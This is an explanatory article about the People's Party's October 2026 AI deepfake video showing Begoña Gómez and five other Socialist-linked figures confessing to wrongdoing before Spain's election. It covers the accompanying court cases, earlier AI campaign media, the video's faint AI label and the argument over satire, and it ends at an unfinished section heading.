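# The People's Party's deepfake video of Begoña Gómez and Spain's 2026 general election

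## The parties, the people shown in the video and the investigations into them

In October 2026, a few weeks before a general election, Spain's main opposition party posted a video made with artificial intelligence in which six real people appear to confess to wrongdoing. None of them spoke the words. All six have ties to the Socialist party, which was then in government. The best known is Begoña Gómez, the wife of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez. The others are José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, a former prime minister; José Luis Ábalos, a former minister; Santos Cerdán, once the party's third-ranking official; Leire Díez, a former party member; and Montse Mínguez, the party's spokeswoman. Courts had opened criminal cases against at least four of the six, so many viewers already knew something about the accusations before they saw the invented confessions.

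### The parties and their leaders

The Socialist party (PSOE), the main party of the Spanish centre-left, had led the government since 2018 without a majority of its own. According to Xinhua's *Spanish PM calls early general election in November* (2026), it held 121 of the 350 seats in Congress, the lower house, and its coalition partner, the left-wing alliance Sumar, held 26. Together they were 29 seats short of a majority, so they needed votes from smaller parties, such as the Basque Nationalist Party and the Catalan Republican Left, to pass any law. On Friday, October 2, the opposition and Junts, a conservative Catalan party, defeated two government decrees on housing. The following Monday, Sánchez announced an early election for November 29.

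Sánchez's main rival was Alberto Núñez Feijóo, 65, who leads the conservative People's Party (PP), which posted the video. Feijóo governed the region of Galicia from 2009 to 2022 and won four absolute majorities there, according to Xinhua's *Spain's right-wing parties win parliamentary majority as vote counting nears completion* (2026). He took over the PP in 2022 and led it to first place in the 2023 general election, but could not find enough support in Congress to become prime minister. Vox, a far-right party led by Santiago Abascal, is to the PP's right. When Sánchez called the election, polls pointed to a PP government with Vox's support. Reuters' *Spanish PM Sanchez calls snap election* (2026) noted that this would put a far-right party in central government for the first time since Spain's return to democracy.

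After the Socialists lost the election, Sánchez resigned as head of the party on November 30 and will not take up his seat in Congress, according to El Español's *Sánchez dimite como secretario general del PSOE y no recogerá su acta* (2026). On December 5 Francina Armengol, the speaker of Congress, took charge of a caretaker committee that will run the party (Martí, 2026, *Armengol alaba a Sánchez tras ponerse al frente de la comisión gestora*). Sánchez remains acting prime minister. The new parliament cannot vote on a successor until it meets on December 23.

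### The pre-campaign and the Central Electoral Board

Spanish law sets the vote for the 54th day after the official gazette publishes the decree calling the election, with an official campaign of fifteen days near the end of that period. In 2026 the campaign ran from November 13 to November 27, followed by a day of silence before the vote. The weeks between the decree and November 13 were the pre-campaign. elDiario.es' *El PSOE estudia demandar al PP por un vídeo hecho con IA* (2026) dates from October 22, so the video belongs to the pre-campaign, about three weeks before the official campaign opened.

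During the pre-campaign, parties hold rallies, give interviews and attack each other much as they do in any other month. Until the campaign opens, however, the electoral law forbids them to seek votes through posters or commercial advertising space, or to place advertisements for votes in the press, on radio or in digital media. A post on a party's own social media account is harder to classify, because the party pays nobody to carry it and may describe it as ordinary political speech.

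The Central Electoral Board (Junta Electoral Central) supervises Spain's national elections and rules on complaints about them. Eight of its thirteen members are Supreme Court judges chosen by lottery, and the other five are professors proposed by the parties in Congress.

### What a deepfake is

A deepfake is a video, image or audio clip made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The term covers both crude face swaps and scenes generated entirely with AI.

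Software can copy a person's face and voice without their participation or knowledge. Copying the face starts with photographs or footage, which are easy to find for a politician. Software converts these into numbers that represent the face's distinguishing features. A video generator, trained on a very large amount of footage to reproduce how heads turn and how light falls on skin, then produces new frames. It usually starts with random visual noise and removes it step by step, guiding each step towards a picture that fits both the face and a written description of the scene. A second model converts a voice recording into numbers for timbre, pitch and accent, then reads any script in that voice. In 2023, Microsoft researchers showed with a system called VALL-E that three seconds of speech could be enough. The last step is to match the lips to the sound, though some newer generators produce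 picture and speech together.

### Begoña Gómez and the Complutense University

Gómez has made her career in marketing, consulting and fundraising, and her link to the Socialist party is her marriage. The case against her concerns her work at the Complutense, a large public university in Madrid. According to a court order reported by the Spanish news agency EFE, that work began in 2012, well before Sánchez took office, when she became co-director of continuing-education courses in fundraising. She later co-directed a master's degree and, from 2020, a chair in "competitive social transformation". Such a chair is a programme with outside sponsors, and running one does not make a person a professor. The university has since decided not to renew the chair.

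Gómez still faces accusations of influence peddling and embezzlement. The accusers argue that she peddled influence by using her position as the prime minister's wife to obtain work. The embezzlement accusation is that Cristina Álvarez, an adviser on the state payroll in the prime minister's office, spent working hours on Gómez's university business. Gómez denies both charges. Sánchez's office calls the case politically motivated and says it grew out of a false allegation based on fake news, according to Reuters' *Spanish PM's wife will face jury trial over embezzlement charges, court rules* (2026).

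What a foreign reader may find strangest is that the state prosecutors agree with the defence. In Spain a judge directs the investigation, and any citizen or association may join a criminal case as an accuser even without having suffered harm. Far-right groups filed the original complaint against Gómez. Judge Juan Carlos Peinado opened the investigation in April 2024, and Sánchez briefly considered resigning over it. The prosecutors have since asked more than once for the case to end, and it has gone on because the private accusers wanted it to and the judge sided with them. He turned down one such request, which the defence had also made, in November 2025, according to Ara's *Judge Peinado refuses to dismiss the case against Begoña Gómez and indicts* (2025). He refused to close the case again in May 2026, when Hazte Oír, an ultraconservative Catholic campaign group, was asking for 24 years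 in prison. (The English headline of that report, Ara's *The judge Peinado dismisses the case against Begoña Gómez once again* (2026), has it backwards: he dismissed her appeal.)

By June 2026, the higher court that reviewed Peinado's decisions had overruled or amended them about twenty times, according to *Bisturí a la sección 23 de la Audiencia de Madrid* (2026), published by the left-leaning outlet El Plural. That month he ordered a trial, took away Gómez's passport and told her to report regularly to the court. On July 16 the Madrid provincial court lifted those restrictions and struck out an accusation of corruption in business, but it kept the jury trial. Reuters counted one dropped charge, while Pascual (2026), in *La Audiencia de Madrid avala a Peinado pero devuelve el pasaporte a*, counted two. By both accounts, the same two charges remain.

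The July ruling also undid the June order for trial, so Peinado had to issue a new one (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026, *El giro inesperado del jurado que irrumpe en el caso Begoña Gómez*). He did so on September 21, six days before his retirement. He imposed no restrictions on Gómez this time but asked for her last five tax returns, in case a court later orders her to pay (Araque Conde, 2026, *El juez Peinado envía a juicio con jurado a Begoña Gómez por*). Álvarez faces trial with her on the embezzlement charge alone (Pérez Medina, 2026, *Así serán los próximos pasos tras la apertura de juicio a Begoña*). Hazte Oír now wants a 13-year sentence for Gómez. Peinado accepted its indictment although her lawyer had called it defective (El Español, 2026, *El juez Peinado manda a juicio ante jurado a Begoña Gómez por*).

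Peinado ties the rise in Gómez's pay from the Complutense, from 750 to 14,900 euros in six years, to the creation of the chair, according to El Español's *Los cinco episodios que relata el juez Peinado que rebaten la tesis* (2026). The figures show that she earned more once the chair existed, but not how it came about, and influence peddling requires that someone exploit a personal relationship to sway a public official. On October 7 the prosecutors again asked for an acquittal and said that neither Gómez nor Álvarez had obtained any "direct or indirect benefit" from the chair, as El Español's *La Fiscalía insiste en pedir la absolución de Begoña Gómez ante su* (2026) reported.

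Another Madrid judge, Coro Monreal, has declined to investigate part of the same matter. Vox had filed a separate criminal complaint about a software platform linked to the chair. The consultancy Deloitte won a 60,000-euro contract for the platform in October 2023. Gómez later set up a company, Transforma TSC, and Vox alleged that she had used the university to help her own business. Monreal saw no sign that Gómez had exercised "any influence" over the official who started the contract. She described the complaint as suspicion and conjecture, and pointed out that Gómez's experience at the university predated her husband's time in office. Her decision covers only that contract and does not bind the court that will try the main case, but it does address the central question of whether Gómez put pressure on anybody.

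If the court convicts Gómez and Álvarez of embezzlement, the Complutense University wants more than 113,000 euros from them and control of the software, according to *La Complutense se suma al frente contra Begoña Gómez y su asesora* (Ibáñez, 2026).

When the video appeared, Gómez was awaiting trial, and no court had convicted her. In *La Audiencia Provincial de Madrid se prepara para juzgar a Begoña Gómez*, Pérez (2026) expected the trial in spring 2027. The case was still open after the election. On December 5, El Plural's *Día I post Sánchez* (2026) appeared beside a link to a story about the accusers pressing the judge who succeeded Peinado. Influence peddling by a private individual carries six months to two years in prison, and embezzlement carries up to eight years in aggravated cases. Reuters adds that Spanish juries convict in about 90 percent of trials, but that rate is a poor guide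 to this case because most jury trials in Spain concern killings, where prosecutors normally want a conviction.

### The other five

In July 2026 a court convicted Sánchez's brother, who does not appear in the video, of administrative misconduct and barred him from public office for nine years.

**José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero** was the Socialist prime minister from 2004 to 2011 and remained one of Sánchez's most prominent supporters. Critics allege that he helped arrange the Sánchez government's 2021 rescue of Plus Ultra, a small airline, with 53 million euros of public money. He denies any part in it. By September 2026 a judge's inquiries had reached his family. According to a headline that ran beside Araque Conde's report on Gómez, the judge had summoned Zapatero's daughters for November 30 and ordered a wider analysis of some jewels. That date turned out to be the day after the election.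 A summons of this kind is a step in an investigation and does not establish that Zapatero or his daughters are guilty.

**José Luis Ábalos** helped Sánchez come to power. He was the party's organisation secretary, the official who runs its internal operations, from 2017 to 2021, and transport minister from 2018 to 2021. In what the press calls the Koldo case, investigators mainly accuse him and his adviser Koldo García of taking illegal payments from public contracts for face masks during the pandemic. The party suspended Ábalos in February 2024, when he refused to give up his seat in Congress. In November 2025 prosecutors asked for 24 years in prison, and a Supreme Court judge ordered him into custody because he might flee. He denies the charges and was in prison awaiting trial at the end of 2025.

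**Santos Cerdán** succeeded Ábalos as organisation secretary in 2021. His fall did the party more immediate damage than Ábalos's because he still held the post. In June 2025 the Civil Guard's anti-corruption unit, the UCO, gave the Supreme Court a report based partly on recordings García had made. The UCO concluded that Cerdán had managed illegal commissions on public works. He resigned and was in custody from June 30 to November 19, when he was released while the investigation continued. Cerdán denies taking money and disputes the recordings. His case had not gone to trial by the end of 2025.

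**Leire Díez**, a former PSOE local councillor who had worked in state-owned companies, was little known in Spain before May 2025, when the press published recordings of her apparently seeking compromising material on officers of the UCO, the unit investigating people close to the government. Newspapers called her the party's "plumber", Spanish slang for someone who quietly fixes political problems. Díez said that she was a journalist researching a book and that nobody in the party had sent her. The PSOE, which she left in June 2025, also denied having given her any such task. A Madrid judge opened an investigation into possible bribery and influence peddling. In December 2025 police arrested her in a separate inquiry into public contracts, and a judge released her under conditions. Like Cerdán, she had not stood trial by the end of that year. The cases against Díez, Cerdán and Ábalos are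 described here as they stood in December 2025 and may have changed since.

**Montse Mínguez**, a member of Congress from Catalonia, became the spokeswoman of the party's national leadership in July 2025, after Cerdán's resignation forced a reshuffle. Her job includes answering for the party in public on the cases of the people beside her in the video. She was not a suspect in any of those cases at the end of 2025.

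## AI-generated campaign videos before October 2026

The People's Party had already put Begoña Gómez in an AI-generated video in March 2025, nineteen months before the one with the invented confessions. The earlier video, "The Island of Corruption", parodied *La isla de las tentaciones*, the Spanish version of the reality show *Temptation Island*. It showed people close to Pedro Sánchez as its cast.

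### The People's Party's parodies of 2025

The parody lasted a little over half a minute. According to Ara's *PP's problems with the Dominican Republic over a video of Sánchez* (2025), the supposed contestants were Sánchez and Gómez, Ábalos and his former adviser Koldo García, the businessman Víctor de Aldama, and Francina Armengol. Most of them wore swimsuits on a tropical beach, and the software had given some of them statuesque bodies. The only speech Ara describes is a narrator welcoming viewers to the island, so the joke did not depend on anybody believing that Sánchez or Gómez had said something.

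The party withdrew the video in less than a day, for a reason that had nothing to do with the people in it. The real show films in the Dominican Republic, and the closing seconds combined that country's flag and map with the words corruption, lust, ambition and lies. The Dominican government called this an "incomprehensible attack". The PP apologised and deleted the post, as Spain in English's *Opposition party's 'Corruption Island' video angers Dominican Republic* (2025) also reported, and Sánchez offered his own apology on Spain's behalf from a summit in Brussels. (Ara puts publication on Thursday, March 6. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI systems, gives March 5.)

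The Socialists mostly laughed at the video. Party leaders reposted a tweet saying that the PP was trying to humiliate the prime minister by giving him a very good physique. The video used the faces of six real people, but the PP had to apologise only for including a flag.

PP sources quoted in Ara's *Sánchez in a swimsuit or Errejón on 8-M* were pleased with the attention the row over the island video had brought, and said they would not give up any tool for fighting the government. The PP had a practical reason to want attention online. In a January 2025 poll by the state research centre CIS, Vox was the most popular party among voters aged 18 to 24, with 22.9 percent, while the largest group of PP voters was between 55 and 64. The PP had just hired Aleix Sanmartín, a consultant who had previously worked for the Socialists, and had set up a team to work only on AI. Xavier Tomàs, a communication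 consultant, told Ara that the island video made "noise" without persuading anyone. He thought the PP's next AI video, for International Women's Day on March 8, had a clearer purpose, which was to discourage women who normally vote for the left.

The PP's Madrid branch made a video about Pepe Álvarez, the leader of the UGT, one of Spain's two largest trade unions. In it he dances outside a Socialist party office with the image of a shrimp. The union called the video "degrading" and demanded its removal and a public apology, according to Ara's *UGT asks the Madrid People's Party (PP) to remove a video*.

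For Halloween 2025 the national party released "La familia Sánchez", a video that depicted the government as the Addams family. Quevedo-Redondo, Berrocal-Gonzalo and Martín-Jiménez (2026), in *Politainment sintético*, examined this video and the island parody together with eight AI pieces by politicians in other countries. They argue that in this kind of "politainment", or politics packaged as entertainment, the artificiality is part of the appeal, so the content can spread without fooling anyone. They judged that an ordinary viewer could see that AI was involved in all ten cases, which is unsurprising because they chose only cases where the AI was visible. Their judgment does fit the two Spanish videos, though, and a viewer who found the Addams family one unfair would still be unlikely to mistake it for real footage.

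### What other Spanish parties had published

Other parties had started two years earlier. *Los usos de imágenes generadas con IA en la política española* (Rojas-Calderón, 2024) collects 19 examples of AI-generated images from 2022 to 2024, made by parties, the press and government. Many are harmless. In May 2023 the left-wing Catalan party Comuns used AI pictures of pleasant and ruined cities to argue that people should decide the future, and disclosed the use of AI at the start. In July 2023 Sumar posted a TikTok cartoon about a banana with a kitten's face. The banana goes to vote after a nightmare in which a man who looks a little like Sánchez comes screaming out of a toilet marked with the PP and Vox logos.

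On July 4, 2023, less than three weeks before that year's general election, Junts published a spot that opens with an AI-generated Sánchez giving a speech he never gave. He appears to address the people of Catalonia from the Moncloa, the prime minister's official residence, and tells them that the Socialist party "has not delivered" and has paid less than half of what it owes them, just like the PP. The Junts candidate, Míriam Nogueras, then makes her case in an ordinary election message.

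Junts put no disclosure label on the spot. Rojas-Calderón found that the voice was practically Sánchez's own, but the face was a poor likeness and the lips did not match the words, which made the fakery obvious at first sight. ElNacional.cat (2023), reporting on a teaser the day before, similarly described "an animated face that is not quite his". The spot had about 1,700 views on YouTube when Rojas-Calderón checked. Junts also posted it on its other accounts, but the low YouTube figure may help explain why so few people remembered the spot in 2026.

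The Socialists' best-known contribution was a still image. On November 18, 2023, during a mass protest in Madrid against an amnesty for Catalan separatists, the party's communications director, Ion Antolín, shared an AI picture of furious demonstrators behind a police barrier outside the party's headquarters, without labeling it as AI. Some of the faces were visibly distorted, and users of X attached a note saying that AI had made the image. It still reached 2.8 million views. Four days later the PP posted a photograph of Sánchez's new cabinet with Catalan and Basque separatist leaders added at the back, calling it the "first complete photo" of the government. The party deleted the post after a few days. Rojas-Calderón notes that the PP could have made that picture without AI.

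In April 2024 the liberal party Ciudadanos released a more realistic poster, which showed Sánchez shaking hands with Carles Puigdemont, the leader of Junts, as though on a state visit to an independent Catalonia. Rojas-Calderón considers the two figures hyperrealistic. The party gave no warning that AI had made them, although it wrongly announced that the poster was the first AI-made campaign poster in Spain.

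By November 2025 Junts had gone back to cartoons. On the day it announced that it would block about fifty laws, its politicians shared a mock video game in which Nogueras knocks out Sánchez (Ara, *Miriam Nogueras knocks out Pedro Sánchez in a Juntos video game*, 2025). The mock game may not have involved AI.

There is little evidence about AI-generated videos from Vox, or from any party in the regional elections that began in Extremadura in December 2025. Neither academic collection includes a Vox video, and the latest case in either dates from October 2025. But Rojas-Calderón describes his search as unsystematic, and Quevedo-Redondo and her co-authors wanted clear illustrations from around the world, so Vox could have published such videos without appearing in either collection.

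### Deepfakes of rivals in other countries

When Joe Biden announced in 2023 that he would seek re-election as US president, the Republican Party responded with "Beat Biden", an advertisement showing the disasters it expected from a second term. Pardo Beltran describes it as the first campaign advertisement made entirely of AI-generated images. It did not include any invented speech by Biden.

Two and a half years later, the party's Senate campaign organisation, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, did make a deepfake of an opponent speaking. During the government shutdown of October 2025, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told Punchbowl News that "every day gets better for us", a remark the news site published only as text. On October 17 the committee released a 30-second video in which an AI-generated Schumer repeats the sentence several times and grins. NPR's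 *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) gives the rest of the quotation, in which Schumer says that his party had prepared for a fight over health care and had not given in to threats. The video omits this, and a narrator says that Democrats "love" the harm the shutdown is doing. The video also includes real footage of military personnel queuing at a food bank, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

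The fake footage had a small transparent mark reading "AI GENERATED" in the bottom right-hand corner. On YouTube the video also carried the platform's notice for altered or synthetic content. NPR mentions no action by any election authority. In its defence, the committee argued that the words were Schumer's own and that video let voters "see and hear" them. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that the committee could have put the quotation over a photograph, as campaigns often do. His objection seems right, because a grin and a tone of voice are evidence of what a speaker meant, and the committee had made them up. Farid also doubted that people scrolling their feeds would notice the mark. Reporters at right-leaning publications were uneasy too. One of them, Ramsey Touchberry of the *Washington Examiner*, had never before seen the committee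 use AI to make a fake video of an opponent.

A few weeks before, on the eve of the shutdown, Donald Trump had posted a less realistic video that went further in making up Schumer's words. In it, a fake Schumer swears and says "nobody likes Democrats anymore". Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, appears next to him in a cartoon sombrero and moustache. NPR judged the video easy to recognise as fake. Trump published it on Truth Social, which his own media company runs, so he did not depend on another firm's rules.

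Argentina had both sorts. In September 2024 President Javier Milei shared an AI video in which the leaders of the rival Kirchnerist movement are zombies and he is the lion who saves the country. Quevedo-Redondo and her co-authors classify it as satire. In May 2025, on the eve of a city election in Buenos Aires, accounts that supported Milei's party circulated a realistic deepfake in which former president Mauricio Macri appeared to withdraw his own party's leading candidate and endorse Milei's. Unlike the American videos, the deepfake did not come from a party's official account. The city's electoral tribunal ordered X to remove the posts. Its decision was much simpler than it would have been for an insult or a joke, because the deepfake concerned who was standing in an election only hours away.

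### Was the October 2026 video a first for Spain?

Two weeks before the 2026 election, the Italian channel Sky TG24 called the PP's confession video unprecedented in the headline *Deep fake in campagna elettorale, la mossa inedita dei popolari* (2026). The PP's spokesman Borja Sémper had also praised the video's "originality" (Barrionuevo, *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE*, 2026). Whether the video was new depends on which aspect of it is meant.

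The PP alone had already published several AI-generated videos of political opponents in 2025, including one with Gómez. Those videos imitated the look of a television show or film and were recognizable as parodies from the first second. The October video instead uses realistic copies of people. In one fabricated line, the copy of Gómez says she has her university chair thanks to her husband, according to EITB's *Begoña Gómez lleva a tribunales el vídeo que el PP hizo* (2026).

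Junts, another Spanish party, had already made a copy of an opponent speak in the first person in 2023, also before a general election. The video had no label and the voice was nearly perfect, but the face was too crude to convince anybody. The fake Sánchez confessed, in a sense, to underfunding Catalonia, which was Junts' campaign message. At worst, a viewer could conclude that Sánchez had treated Catalonia badly, whereas the copy of Gómez admits to something much closer to what a court was about to try her for.

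Convincing deepfakes of Spanish politicians had also come from outside the parties. For the 2023 election, the Spanish section of Amnesty International commissioned one in which the candidates promise, from the government's podium, to respect human rights. Iervese and Riccardi describe how the deepfaked Sánchez promises to shed light on the deaths and disappearances of migrants at the Melilla border in 2022. The video opens with a notice that it is fake and closes with the line "This video is not real, but we would like it to be". The technique is much the same as the PP's, but Amnesty used it to show the candidates making promises that it wanted them to keep.

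Before the previous general election, the PP may already have published a video manipulated to show Sánchez making an admission he never made. *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), from Birdwatch Archive, preserves a June 2023 note in which X users called a video of Sánchez false and edited. They linked to a report by the radio network Cadena SER that TikTok had removed a video, manipulated by the PP, in which he says that he called the election early to find himself a personal way out. The note does not mention AI, and cutting and rejoining real footage would be enough to produce such a clip.

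The claim holds only in a fairly narrow form. Among the documented cases, the October 2026 video is the first in which a Spanish party used AI to make realistic copies of its opponents confess to wrongdoing. Even the Schumer video, the closest foreign parallel, was based on a sentence he had really said. Because so little is known about Vox and the regional campaigns of 2025 and 2026, an earlier Spanish example could still turn up.

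## The video of October 2026 and its AI label

The People's Party posted the video on its national X account, @ppopular, at 22:18 on Wednesday, October 21, 2026, thirty-nine days before the vote. The time comes from *The Small Print* (2026) by Token Runner, a small independent site that makes explanatory films about AI and examined the post closely. The party also posted the video on Instagram and TikTok. Newspapers covered it the next day. The video is vertical, and a closing card appears after 46.5 seconds, so it probably lasts less than a minute.

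There was almost certainly only one video of confessions, though outlets differ. Sky TG24 wrote of a series, and Izquierda Unida, a left-wing party, also used the plural in the complaint reported in Mundo Obrero's *IU denuncia el uso «vergonzoso y peligroso» de la IA* (2026). But EITB and Vázquez Gago (2026), in *Diario de precampaña*, describe a single video with all six people in it, and Token Runner traces it to a single post. The plural probably arose because Izquierda Unida was objecting to the PP's use of AI throughout the pre-campaign, and the PP had posted another AI video, of Sánchez, the week before.

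### Sánchez's original and the change of slogan

The video imitates a real one released by the Socialist party, in which Sánchez himself responds to a visit to Madrid by Javier Milei, the president of Argentina. According to a headline that ran beside Público's *El PSOE estudia demandar al PP tras suplantar con IA la identidad* (2026), Milei insulted Sánchez, attacked a journalist and met again with Isabel Díaz Ayuso, the PP president of the Madrid region, during his day in the city. Milei had already called Gómez corrupt at a Vox rally in Madrid in May 2024, referring to her as Sánchez's wife without naming her. Spain responded by withdrawing its ambassador from Buenos Aires.

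Sánchez's slogan, "zurdos y orgullosos" ("lefties and proud"), reclaimed an insult that Milei often uses. In Spain, *zurdo* ordinarily means a left-handed person, and people on the left usually call themselves *de izquierdas*. In Argentina, it is also slang for a left-winger, usually as an insult.

The PP changed the slogan to "lerdos y orgullosos" ("dimwits and proud"). *Lerdos*, meaning slow or dim-witted, differs from *zurdos* only in its first two letters, so a Spanish speaker immediately recognizes the original slogan. The English translation loses the rhyme.

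According to elDiario.es, the PP copied both the staging and the message of Sánchez's post. A viewer who knew the original had good reason to recognise the PP's video as a parody. But because the Socialists had just published a similar video, someone scrolling past might have taken the PP's for a sequel.

### What the copies are made to say

In each of the six lines, as Vázquez Gago describes them, a copy confesses to irregular or criminal conduct and then remarks on whether such conduct is "de zurdos", the sort of thing lefties do. This pattern probably also comes from Sánchez's video, where he would have used it to defend left-wing policies, and the PP replaced those policies with accusations of corruption.

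In the video, the fake Begoña Gómez wonders whether it is lefty to have a university chair because one's husband is the prime minister, and concludes "pues sí, soy zurda" ("well, yes, I'm a lefty"). The line refers to her chair at the Complutense, and her accusers and the defence dispute why she obtained it. EITB's report links to a May 2026 report that the Civil Guard's UCO had found that the chair was created according to the rules. That finding does not settle whether her marriage helped her, but it makes the fake admission more misleading, since a viewer would not guess that police investigators had concluded this. Even taken at face value, the line is not a confession to influence peddling, because it mentions no pressure on any official.

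**José Luis Ábalos and Santos Cerdán.** The bluntest line to reach the headlines is the title of El Español's *Si cobrar mordidas es de zurdos, soy zurdo* (2026) ("If taking kickbacks is for lefties, I'm a lefty"). Unlike the line about the chair, it explicitly describes a crime. The headline does not name the speaker, but the masculine *zurdo* rules out the three women. The line fits the real accusations against Ábalos, over face mask contracts, and Cerdán, over public works, better than anything alleged about Zapatero. Sánchez had discussed both men's cases, including the Supreme Court's judgment on Ábalos, in Congress on June 24, 2026. La Moncloa's *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno ante el Pleno del Congreso* (2026) transcribes that speech.

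Another masculine line, which El País put in its headline on October 22, is about visiting prostitutes. An adult who pays another adult for sex commits no crime in Spain, so the video mixes alleged offences with conduct that would merely embarrass a politician, especially one from a party that calls itself feminist.

**José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero.** The video shows a deepfake of the former prime minister confessing in the same form as the others. The best-known allegation against the real Zapatero, which he denies, concerns the Plus Ultra rescue.

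**Leire Díez.** EITB says the copies talk about matters that had already caused public controversy, and for Díez the obvious one is the leaked recordings. According to Spain in English's *Smear campaigns & 'mafia practices'* (2025), she appears to suggest in the recordings that a police officer and a businessman might get lenient treatment from the courts in exchange for damaging information about senior UCO officers. She denied orchestrating a smear campaign.

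**Montse Mínguez**'s place in the video is the hardest to justify. The other five had been the subject of judicial inquiries or serious public allegations, whereas her only known link to those cases was that she had been a spokeswoman for the PSOE. She no longer held that role by October 2026, according to Público, which calls her the party's former spokeswoman. The PP extended the accusation to her by giving her the same kind of line as the others.

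### The label

The PP disclosed its use of AI in a label at the bottom centre of the picture, which reads "Contenido generado con IA" ("content generated with AI"). Token Runner measured the label on frames of 768 by 1,344 pixels. The line of text takes up about 1.6 percent of the frame's height, and its three capital letters are each about 1.1 percent, or roughly 15 pixels. On a phone that shows the picture 14 centimetres high, the capitals are about 1.5 millimetres tall and the other letters are smaller. Feeds often play vertical videos at less than full height, which makes the label smaller still.

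The lettering is also semi-transparent, so how well it stands out depends on the background. Token Runner gives no figure for the contrast. The closing card has no label, but this matters less than the label's size because the viewer has heard all the confessions by then. These measurements come from one small site, but anyone with a copy of the video can repeat them.

Even in larger type, the label "Content generated with AI" would not have made clear that the people shown never spoke the words. The Republican video of Chuck Schumer carried a very similar label, but he really had said the sentence in it, and the makers had only animated it. A Spanish viewer who noticed the PP's label could reasonably have supposed that the PP had done the same with remarks from a court file or a leaked recording. Amnesty International's 2023 deepfake avoided this ambiguity because it was described as fake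 in its notices.

The label was faint, but between October 14 and 17 the X accounts of the national PP and its Madrid branch had published three AI images and one AI video of Sánchez with no label at all, according to *El PP fa la precampanya del 29-N amb fotomuntatges de Sánchez* (2026), from the Catalan site Ciberpoder. That article appeared on October 20, and the labelled video followed the next evening. It is not known whether the criticism influenced the decision to add a label. The party may instead have seen that realistic confessions by six people carried more legal risk than a photomontage. A later section discusses whether the label satisfied the law.

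### Views

By October 22, the video had almost two million views, according to El País. Europa Press, a Spanish news agency, reported more than 500,000 on Instagram and more than 200,000 on TikTok the same day, which would leave up to about 1.3 million for X. The X post showed 1,383,910 video views when Token Runner checked it on October 28. If El País was counting in the same way, the video got most of its X views within about a day of its release, when the Socialists had said only that they were considering legal action.

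These figures count plays, and one person can account for several. They also include viewers outside Spain and people who scrolled on before any confession was complete. But they leave out everyone who came across the video through the press. Público and La Voz de Galicia published stills from it, and El Español and El País put fabricated lines in their headlines. Token Runner did not show a frame or repeat a line.

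X also counts how often a post appears on somebody's screen, whether or not the video plays. By that measure, the post had 2,362,272 views on October 27. One of the PP's unlabelled images from the week before, which showed Sánchez kissing Ábalos, who wore an orange prison jumpsuit, had passed 2.8 million views in less time, between Saturday, October 17, and the following Tuesday morning. The confession video's reach on X was therefore not exceptional, even for the PP that month. It drew more attention from lawyers and ministers because of the words it attributed to people.

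### Who made it, and what the platforms did

The People's Party (PP) published the video on its official accounts, and its spokesman defended it. Cruz Martín (2026) describes it as the PP's own creation in *Sánchez confirma que Begoña Gómez ha denunciado al PP por el vídeo*, written for the public broadcaster RTVE.

It is much less clear who wrote the lines and generated the pictures. The PP had set up a team to work only on AI by early 2025, and that team is the natural candidate, but an outside agency could equally have done the work. It is also unclear which software the makers used. Barrionuevo confirms that the video recreates voices as well as faces, but many tools can do that. The frame size of 768 by 1,344 pixels is a faint clue, because it is a standard output size for several AI image generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, whereas phone video normally measures 1,080 by 1,920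 or 720 by 1,280. The makers may therefore have generated still portraits and then animated them. But editing or compression can also change a video's dimensions, and the size could not identify a specific product.

No platform is known to have added its own warning. Token Runner studied the X post in detail and mentions only the party's label, which is weak evidence that X had attached nothing prominent. It doesn't show what Instagram or TikTok did. In earlier cases, YouTube had put a notice on the Schumer video, and X users had added a note to the Socialists' AI picture of demonstrators.

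The video was still on X on October 28, a week after its release. That day, Sánchez revealed that Gómez had filed a denuncia over it.

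## The public argument over satire and deception

On October 22, the day after posting the video, the People's Party invoked a right to satire, El Español reported, and said it was criticising Sánchez's "hypocrisy", according to El Plural's *El PP traspasa todos los límites al suplantar con IA la identidad* (2026). The party never claimed that the confessions were genuine. Its opponents had several different objections, and over the next three weeks the two sides often failed to address each other's arguments.

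### What each side said

The video's most prominent defender was Borja Sémper, the PP's national spokesman, whom the party had just placed third on Feijóo's list of candidates for Madrid. He praised the video's originality and told reporters that there would be a problem if the PP had maliciously tried to make people believe the figures were real. But "everyone can see", he said, that the party was using digital tools to expose Socialist hypocrisy. The Guardian carried his remarks on October 23, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Spain's People's Party Posts AI Deepfake Ad of Socialist-Linked Figures* (2026). Barrionuevo reported that Ester Muñoz, who speaks for the PP in Congress, also defended the video.

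The Socialist party's headquarters called the video "deplorable" and said it was considering legal action. Izquierda Unida called the PP's use of AI "shameful and dangerous". Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, told the public broadcaster TVE that the video was "a colossal lie" and that it was intolerable for a party to publish such a thing on its official accounts. He said it was "very easy for anyone who isn't used to AI" to confuse the video with reality.

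In an October 28 interview with the podcast *Keep it cutre*, Sánchez called the PP's use of AI "crude and irresponsible", according to EITB. El Español's *Begoña Gómez denuncia al PP por suplantar su imagen en el vídeo* (2026) reports that he also accused the PP of using "harassers' techniques" and Feijóo of "validating" the video. Feijóo's party had published the video and his spokesman had defended it, so he had at least tolerated it. Feijóo's best-documented statements about Gómez are older and concern her court case.

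The PP replied the same morning by asking whether the PSOE had reported Leire Díez yet. Zahinos González (2026), in *El PP de Feijóo responde a la denuncia de Begoña Gómez*, put the question in her headline, and Cruz Martín described the party's tone as ironic. Díez was an odd choice of name because she had herself gone to court five days earlier to demand that the PP take the video down.

Sánchez was still raising the subject on November 15, two days into the official campaign. At an event where he predicted he would win the election, he denounced the PP's deepfakes "against his wife and against him", according to Europa Press' *Sánchez reivindica a Carlos Cuerpo frente al "equipo contrario"* (2026). By then he was complaining about the confession video and the AI pictures of himself together.

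These exchanges mixed four questions: whether viewers could be deceived, whether the lines were fair comment, whether a politician's spouse is a fair target, and whether a party posting from its official account has a higher duty than a comedian. A voter might think nobody could mistake the video for real footage and still object to its use of Gómez.

### Could viewers take it for real?

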